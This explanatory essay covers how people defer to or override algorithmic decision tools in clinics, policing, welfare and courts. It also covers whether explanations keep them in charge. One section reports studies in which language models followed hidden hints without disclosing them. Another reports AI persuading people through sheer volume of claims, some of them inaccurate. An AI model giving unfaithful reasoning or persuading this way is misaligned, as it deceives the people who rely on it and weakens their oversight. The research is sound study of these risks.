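In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult with real patients rather than written cases, in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised internship. As they fill in a patient's record, a language model checks it in the background. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that clinicians may ignore. A red alert opens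 a window that they must acknowledge before continuing, but they still make the decision.

Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and independent physicians then looked for errors in the records. The study covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Per 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and about 7 fewer had a treatment error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

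This comparison measures the effect of having the tool. It gives neither an override rate nor the advice effect as defined here, because nobody varied the advice while keeping the patient the same. The raters also worked from written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may come from better notes rather than better care. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

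Clinicians had to click a button to request feedback from an earlier version of Penda's tool, and did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda's quality team checked 100 cases, it found no unsafe responses, but it found many cases in which the clinician hadn't acted on correct and useful feedback. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 study of 16 Penda clinics, also found that clinicians ignored many beneficial recommendations. Clinicians had told other researchers that they lost confidence in the tool after it gave responses that didn't fit the case. This is algorithm aversion, although the usual pattern in diagnostic tasks is too much deference.

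An AI tool can also influence decisions before it gives any advice. Over the study, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, because clinicians had learned what would trigger one. A log of their responses to alerts would not capture this influence.

### Police and job centres

Spain's police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer asks her questions and enters the answers, and the software returns a level from no risk to extreme risk. Her protection depends on that level. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time. At the highest, they may guard her house or track the aggressor's movements.

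Spanish police officers may raise the risk level that VioGén assigns if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, so they overrode it in about 5%. Spanish officials gave about the same figure a decade later. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the 95% that the decision is being left to an algorithm. That may be true, but the override rate can't establish it, because nobody has reported what level the same officers would have chosen without the software.

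The outcomes show only that there were errors to catch. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because even a good score will miss many deaths if most women score low. Suppose 90 of every 100 women score low and each of the other ten is ten times as likely to be killed. The women with low scores would still account for 47% of the deaths (90/190). But about 14% of the women with a low score later reported further harm, so officers had good reason not to rely on the score alone. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025)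 reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in it.

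In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. These are opinions rather than override rates, but they show that a tool can decide who is eligible for help without convincing many of the staff who use it that it is right. Clerks chose from a fixed set of answers, including 22 for the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who thought a profile unfair could perhaps have changed it by choosing a different answer. An override log would not have recorded this as a disagreement, because the software would have produced the profile the clerk wanted.

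### Child-welfare workers who caught the errors

The best field evidence of people resisting a tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or above, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

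After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the software wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues study errors that would have been unethical to plant in live cases. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

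Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory and overrode the software on the other 34%, despite the extra step. Of the cases marked mandatory only because of the fault, they investigated 57% and overrode 43%. They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. When social workers visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but only 15% of the others.

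The fault also allows a rough estimate of the advice effect. Among families whose correct score should have triggered a mandatory investigation, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed. On that evidence, wrongly low scores had almost no effect on the most serious cases. Yet the share of such cases that workers investigated had risen from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the tool, a rise that De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the launch.

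These findings may be compatible because the fault did not affect scores at random. Replacing a family's history with zeros would lower the score most for families with long records, which workers could still read. They may have been correcting the errors that were easiest to see. The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the same model would have produced from the right data. Workers who notice errors caused by missing records might do much worse at noticing when a model misinterprets complete ones.

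### Judges who choose when to agree

American courts have given judges risk scores to help them decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters expected the scores to greatly reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising the research up to 2020, say that later studies found no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

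Following risk scores selectively can be worse than either following them consistently or ignoring them. Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants widened after the state introduced a risk score. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode a low or moderate rating more often when the defendant was black. A single statewide override rate would not have shown either pattern.

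Researchers have to withhold an algorithm's score to learn what a judge would have done without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what the researchers believed was the first real-world randomised trial of this kind. In randomly selected cases, a judge received a recommendation and scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial tool. The judge decided the remaining cases without them. Comparing the two groups of cases shows the effect of receiving advice, but the trial didn't alter what the advice said.

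*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) uses such a trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. As in the New York bail study, the tool alone is hard to evaluate because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Triage Score* (2026) extends the work with a second trial, in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had and so could account for more of the reasons behind each decision.

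### What makes people defer

Spanish officers kept 95% of scores, while Allegheny's workers rejected a third of the mandatory ones. Their jobs differ in several ways that probably contribute to this gap, and no single trait explains it.

Workload is the most familiar explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision aids. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made the same point about overseers with tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A caseworker who doesn't have time to read the whole file can't look through it for evidence against the score.

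But busy clinicians sometimes dismiss advice too. At Penda, they began to ignore alerts when the tool raised too many, and the team had to make its red alerts rarer. Busy people tend to do whatever takes the least work, so they are likely to accept a decision the software has already filled in and to close an alert that calls for an extra blood test.

The fear of blame can push in either direction too. Suppose a caseworker cares only about avoiding blame. Let B_O be the blame she expects if she overrules the tool and turns out to be wrong, and B_F the blame if she follows it and turns out to be wrong. By the reasoning that sets a cut-off for action, she should overrule it only when she thinks the probability that it is wrong is at least

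B_O / (B_O + B_F).

If managers blame a clinician or official four times as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken agreement, she will follow the tool's advice until she is 80% sure it's wrong. If they blame both mistakes equally, she will override it once she is 50% sure. An employer can therefore make staff defer to the tool without forbidding overrides.

Experiments support part of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that automation bias fell when people had to account for their decisions to others. Accountability for the quality of the decision raises B_F, while having to justify every departure from the tool raises only B_O. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) lists diffused responsibility, fatigue and pressure to be efficient among the presumed causes of deference. The trial tests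 a remedy, so it can't show how much each cause contributes.

Evidence is mixed on whether people think more independently when they commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, as many designers hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether it gave a first or a second opinion. But average accuracy doesn't measure how doctors handled the AI's mistakes under each arrangement. The dermatology physicians had all recorded an answer first, and still gave up a correct one in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

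Timing also matters because clinicians may find it harder to revise a plan they have told a patient than one they have only typed into a form, even when the advice to change it is right. Penda first considered checking records only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back in front of the patient.

Access to independent evidence seems to matter most, though no experiment described here varied it on its own. Allegheny's workers could hear what the caller had reported and open the family's records, and they had learned to decide cases before the score existed. That experience will disappear as workers who have always had the score replace them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to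 check independently. Checking was hardest for the Dutch officials who received high-risk benefit files with no reasons attached.

A person may add little if she sees only the information the software used. A police officer who has only a woman's answers to the same questionnaire can weigh them differently, but has no new facts. If she also saw the woman trembling, or the husband waiting in the car outside, the officer knows something that the score does not include.

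### When following the tool is right

If a tool is more accurate than its users, they will usually do better by following it. Deference is therefore not always a failing, and even an override rate of 5% might be too high.

In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues found 171 decisions in which the physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, and 48 in which the reverse was true. The physicians ended up with the correct answer in 110 of the first group and 31 of the second, or 141 in all. If they had copied the model every time, they would have been right in 171, and their accuracy over the whole study would have been 87.5% instead of 82.6%. When they kept their own answer in these decisions, they were right only about a third of the time (31 of 92).

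Other trials had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study also failed to outperform the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

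These comparisons favour the software because someone has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them down, which is much of a doctor's work. A model that does better than a physician on a written case may not do better with a confused patient who has forgotten which tablets he takes. The results show that many doctors underuse good advice on written cases, but not that hospitals should remove the doctor.

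A tool can be more accurate than a caseworker on average and still be worth overruling in a particular case. Suppose the tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and the caseworker, working alone, in 80. If she overrules it in five cases and is right in three of them, the pair gets 91 right. Her overrides help as long as she is right in more than half of them, which is possible despite her lower overall accuracy if she steps in only when she knows something the tool doesn't. Allegheny's workers seem to have done roughly this, but the dermatology physicians stuck to their own judgment too often.

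Discretion can also introduce a pattern of error that the tool did not have, as the Kentucky judges show most clearly. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Allegheny, by contrast, the researchers found no sign that overrides increased racial disparities. Whether discretion corrects a tool's errors or adds new ones has to be measured in each place, separately for the groups concerned.

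A worker can also be right to close a case when she fully believes a high risk score. Allegheny's score estimates the risk of future events such as a child's removal from home, but the worker must also consider how recently someone visited the family and what the caller said.

### Oversight as cover for a bad tool

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He claims that people are mostly unable to do this review, because they don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong and often replace a better answer with a worse one when they overrule it.

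His second claim, which follows from the first, is that the promise of human review lets an agency use a disputed tool without showing that it is accurate or fair enough for the purpose. The agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official for failing to catch the error, even though she may have had only six minutes, no access to the data and a manager who questioned every override.

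Spanish police receive training in when to overrule VioGén, and its score is formally a recommendation. But officers nearly always kept the score, so the public could learn little from its formal status about how much protection a woman would get. Medicare's WISeR pilot similarly requires a clinician to review every refusal. That review is useful only if clinicians can and do overturn refusals, and the requirement does not show that they do.

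Allegheny is the strongest counterexample to Green's first claim. People there caught many errors, and a fully automatic system would have acted on every false zero. Although human review often fails, abolishing it in Allegheny would have been a mistake, and Green's proposal doesn't require that. He would have agencies show evidence in advance that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then seek public approval. Allegheny would have had a good case for keeping its reviewers because of how they handled wrong scores. Spain would have needed more evidence than a 5% override rate to show that its oversight worked.

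## Whether explanations keep people in charge

The Dutch officials who received high-risk files without reasons had little to check the score against. An obvious remedy is to show the reasons, in the hope that people will then notice when a recommendation is bad. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

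Suppose the fraud software marks a claim "deny" and gives a missing payslip as the reason. The explanation helps the caseworker only if three things are true. It must be faithful, meaning that the missing payslip led to the "deny". She must be able to check it, which she can't if another agency holds the payslips. And she must actually check it, although she has only six minutes for the file. If any of these fails, she may sign a bad refusal with more confidence than if she had seen no explanation.

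### Heatmaps over the wrong part of the X-ray

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known test of this hope, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They worked through two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model.

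Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps coloured signs of age such as low bone density, and left the lungs mostly blank. The Hospitalist reports the results, measured against the 73% of diagnoses that clinicians got right unaided:

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
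|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points, and adding heatmaps recovered about two of them. That gain may not mean that clinicians spotted the bias, since their accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heatmaps when the model was sound.

The researchers had expected clinicians to see from the heatmaps that the models were biased. The heatmaps correctly showed that the models had relied on the bones, and clinicians know that pneumonia is in the lungs. Some clinicians may not have looked closely, and others may not have understood what the colours meant, a difficulty that Jabbour herself raises. The study can't separate these two causes. It was also a web survey, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. Clinicians might look harder when treating a real patient, though they would also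 have less time.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not how it used them, so a patch of colour over the right lung could come from good or bad reasoning. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, though the last increase could be due to chance.

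The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. Such ratings are poor evidence that explanations keep people in charge, because an explanation that made wrong advice more convincing would also get high ratings.

### Reasons that make advice easier to accept

Some earlier studies found that people make better decisions when they are given explanations of the software's recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that these gains appeared only where the software alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and software together. In that situation, almost anything that makes people follow the software more often, even a meaningless explanation, will improve their results.

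Bansal and colleagues therefore used software about as accurate as the people it advised, so that people would gain nothing by simply copying it. On three datasets, people did better with the software than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Language models produce fluent explanations and can cite sources, which are easier to check than a heatmap. But *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis presented, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

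The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues shows how citations can both help and mislead. The physicians had to judge whether each source supported the model's answer before they settled on their own, so they at least had to consider the explanation. Their behaviour depended heavily on that judgement:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
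|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on the sources made some sense. Among the questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right on 92.9% of those where a source seemed to support its answer and 65.8% of the others. But those percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers had apparent support, so a physician who rejected only unsupported answers would have missed nearly half the mistakes.

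The second row is based on 48 decisions, and nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but some who already found the answer convincing may have rated the sources too generously. In that case, the sources seemed to support the answer partly because the physicians already agreed with it.

A cleaner test would keep the case and the recommendation the same and change only the explanation, just as researchers measure the effect of advice by changing only the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which clinicians saw a model's insulin doses with randomly scrambled reasons and weren't told about the scrambling. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but a hospital could run the same test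 before buying a tool. If scrambled reasons reassured its doctors as much as real ones, the explanations would not be working as a safeguard.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a careful reader can't detect a bad recommendation if the explanation omits what caused it. Researchers test language models for this omission by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the remark changes the model's answer to B, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The reasoning is faithful in this respect if it identifies the remark as an influence on the answer.

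Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow such cues without mentioning them. Newer "reasoning models" write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though it tested only hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. Reasoning models are still far from reliable. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were faithful as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. Both models date from early 2025, so the figure may not hold for the models that hospitals and offices now buy.

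A model's working can also differ from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the models' working acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A keyword count is a crude measure, since text can mention a hint without stating that it determined the answer. But if a product shows only the answer, a clinician using it would miss most of the acknowledgements.

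Suppose a language model reviews benefit claims, and one file contains an old note from a colleague that reads "probably fraud". The model recommends refusal and explains that the May payslip is missing. The caseworker checks and confirms this, but the model would have recommended granting an identical claim without the note. The explanation is true and she has done her job properly, yet she can't see that an unsubstantiated note changed the recommendation. Someone would have to remove the note and run the file again to find out.

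Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is damaged, the answer can't have depended much on that reasoning. Another group examined models' internal activity and found cases in which the answer was set early but the model kept producing reasoning.

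### Explanations that are part of the calculation

Scientist AI's training is meant to penalise statements from the Explainer that don't support the conclusion, because Bengio and colleagues expect such statements to violate the rules of probability somewhere. The confused patient in the earlier example had a 50% risk of deterioration with an infection and a 10% risk without one. A doctor could see with simple arithmetic that no probability of infection would justify an overall risk of 60%.

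This would be an advance over a chatbot, whose training may never compare its reasons with its answer. But so far the case for it rests on an argument about a design, while the hint experiments measured existing systems. Checking the arithmetic also wouldn't catch an error in the inputs. If the Predictor wrongly put the chance of infection at 90% instead of 30%, it would report an overall risk of 46% instead of 22%, and the numbers would still be consistent with each other. Training is supposed to correct that error too, by comparing the estimate with the rest of the evidence, but a penalty only makes errors less common.

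The explanation also has to stop somewhere, and the probability of each statement can come straight from a neural network without further reasons. So the old note in the benefit file could raise the probability of "the claimant has undeclared earnings" without appearing among the statements. Sometimes the note should raise it, because a colleague's suspicion may be good evidence, but the caseworker would still need to know that the note had affected the result. Bengio and colleagues accept that coherent explanations could also conceal an inner optimiser.

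Faithfulness can also make an explanation harder to check. The system may average over several sets of statements, so a complete account of one answer might contain dozens of statements and probabilities. A busy doctor won't read them all. She can check them if the screen shows only the three most important, but something has to choose them, and that choice can mislead her even if each statement is accurate.

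### Explanation as persuasion

An explanation that people can't check may still change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models persuade people when told to do so. In four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, people chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which. In the first three, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

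The AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

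The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no correlation with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

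These results don't show that an AI could talk a doctor into the wrong treatment. The participants were online volunteers discussing politics with strangers. They had little at stake, and no patient to examine or file to consult. The models were told to persuade, whereas a medical tool is supposed to inform. Professional knowledge may also offer some protection, but in these experiments knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's advantage only from 7.0 points to 5.4. Most of the effect on attitudes wore off within five to ten months, but that doesn't help a clinician much, because she acts on the advice the same day.

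The finding about quantity is most likely to matter for hospitals and government offices. If a tool gives twenty reasons for recommending "deny", a caseworker won't have time to check them all, and the length alone may make the recommendation look well supported. A vendor could cause this without intending to persuade anyone, by keeping the style of explanation that users rated most helpful. A short explanation with three reasons that she can look up in the file would probably serve her better, though the experiments didn't test official advice.

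### Evidence for and against

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thinks the problem is starting with a recommendation. Software usually gives an answer and then justifies it, an approach he calls "recommend and defend". He proposes "evaluative AI" instead in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person picks a hypothesis to examine, and the software supplies the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything.

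For a breathless patient, a doctor might ask about heart failure. Suppose 60% of comparable patients with heart failure have swollen ankles, and 15% of those without it do. The usual measure of how far a finding e supports a hypothesis h is its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

For the ankles, the weight is log(0.60/0.15), or about +1.4. If the patient's X-ray shows no fluid on the lungs, which is true of 10% of patients with heart failure and 50% of the others, the weight is log(0.10/0.50), or about −1.6. The doctor sees one finding for heart failure and one against it, and has to decide how to interpret them. The doctor can also dispute either one, for instance because the patient's ankles have been swollen for years.

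*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this approach in two experiments. People who saw weighted evidence decided more accurately than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. They followed wrong advice less often, but were slightly more likely to ignore good advice. They also focused more on the evidence on the screen than on their own background knowledge. This is worrying for child-welfare or police work, where a person's most useful contribution is often information the software lacks.

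The approach also depends on people asking for evidence and weighing it themselves. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) studies a version that shows evidence only when the user asks for it, so a hurried caseworker could decide without seeing any. If the screen showed all the evidence weights, she could add them up for each option and choose the highest total, and the display would again serve as a recommendation.

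A recent trial with specialists gives reason to doubt that removing the single recommendation is enough to keep people in charge. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had rated every choice in advance, and the AI software was often wrong on these cases.

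| What the physician saw | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between one recommendation and a list of options to avoid, so the trial doesn't show that a recommendation beats no advice. It does show that physicians can improve on bad advice. When the single recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a similar treatment, such as a little more fluid, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices that differed more from the recommendation. Physicians who saw several options picked one of them more often than physicians given no advice did (38.5% against 15.6%), and they did so about as often when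 the options were poor as when they were good.

A single answer may give an expert something definite to disagree with. One participant said the AI made them spend more time on the patient because it felt like being watched, and another was frustrated by opposing recommendations with similar confidence. But only a handful of physicians made either comment. The list of options also differed from Miller's proposal, because the software chose the treatments by predicted risk of death and didn't give evidence for and against each. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with his design on physicians' own patients.

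The designer of such a display still decides what it shows. Miller allows the software to filter out unlikely hypotheses, which saves time but can hide the right one. A doctor who carefully weighs pneumonia against heart failure will still miss a blood clot in the lung if the software has left it off the screen and she doesn't think of it herself. In the sepsis trial, when the list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, physicians chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without the advice.

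## What changes when one system advises millions

If a hospital's software doesn't suggest a blood clot and the doctor doesn't think of it, the patient may still get the right diagnosis at another hospital. That depends on the second hospital making different mistakes. If it uses the same software, the software probably won't suggest a clot there either.

### The same mistake in every office

Suppose people can apply to five offices for help, and each office wrongly refuses 10% of those who qualify. If the offices err independently, all five will refuse an average of one in every 100,000 qualified people (0.1⁵). If they all follow one model and make the same errors, all five will refuse 10,000. Each office wrongly refuses 10% in both cases, so an auditor who checked them one at a time wouldn't see the difference.

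Researchers call this reliance on a single algorithm "monoculture." Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that monoculture can also make decisions worse on average, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

An invented example has the same structure as their model. Two hospitals, choosing in random order, each hire one of three surgeons, only one of whom is good. A hospital's own interviews put the good surgeon at the top of their ranking two-thirds of the time, and an algorithm does so 80% of the time. When she isn't ranked first, she is equally likely to come second or third.

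| How the hospitals rank candidates | Each hospital's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both interview | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| One interviews, one uses the algorithm | 40.8% with interviews, 54.2% with the algorithm | 95.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% | 90.0% |

Each hospital does better with the algorithm, whatever the other hospital does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when they both interviewed. If the algorithm has ranked the good surgeon third, the hospital that chooses second misses her too, because it takes the next name on the same bad list, whereas a separate interview would have given her another chance.

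Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. But the loss may be small, and in the example it disappears once the algorithm ranks the good surgeon first more than about 83% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

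Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so the hiring result doesn't directly apply to them. They have more reason to worry that every office will refuse the same person. Appeals are also a concern, because an appeal corrects few mistakes if the official who hears it relies on the same score that misled the caseworker.

### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Buying from several vendors may not solve the problem, because their models may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when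 they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview, but about 20% received none in the simulation. Some of them may have been rightly excluded because they were unsuitable for the job.

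Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1–0.3. If k forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance:

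r + (1 − r)/k.

Averaging the answers of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of the error variance of a single model, compared with 47% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. A ministry that consulted three models would therefore learn little more than it would from one. The comparison with people is rough, because surprises make everyone wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others.

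Questions that every model gets wrong are rarer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it examined were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and a few of those may be mistakes in the answer key. On nearly all the others, at least one model was right, but a clinic with 37 answers wouldn't know which one to believe. Using another model to judge the answers may not help. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake.

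### Whether doctors lose the skill to disagree

Doctors can catch a shared mistake only if they can still do the work without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors at four Polish centres lost this skill. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because they used it only on some days, the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

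The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less focused without them.

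But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The drop was also largest in the centres that started with the highest rates, so the drop could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers described it as generating a hypothesis rather than settling one.

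If the effect is real, it also weakens some of the evidence for the software. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial conducted in those months would have made the software look like an improvement, even though both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before doctors began using it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a more direct test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

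| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

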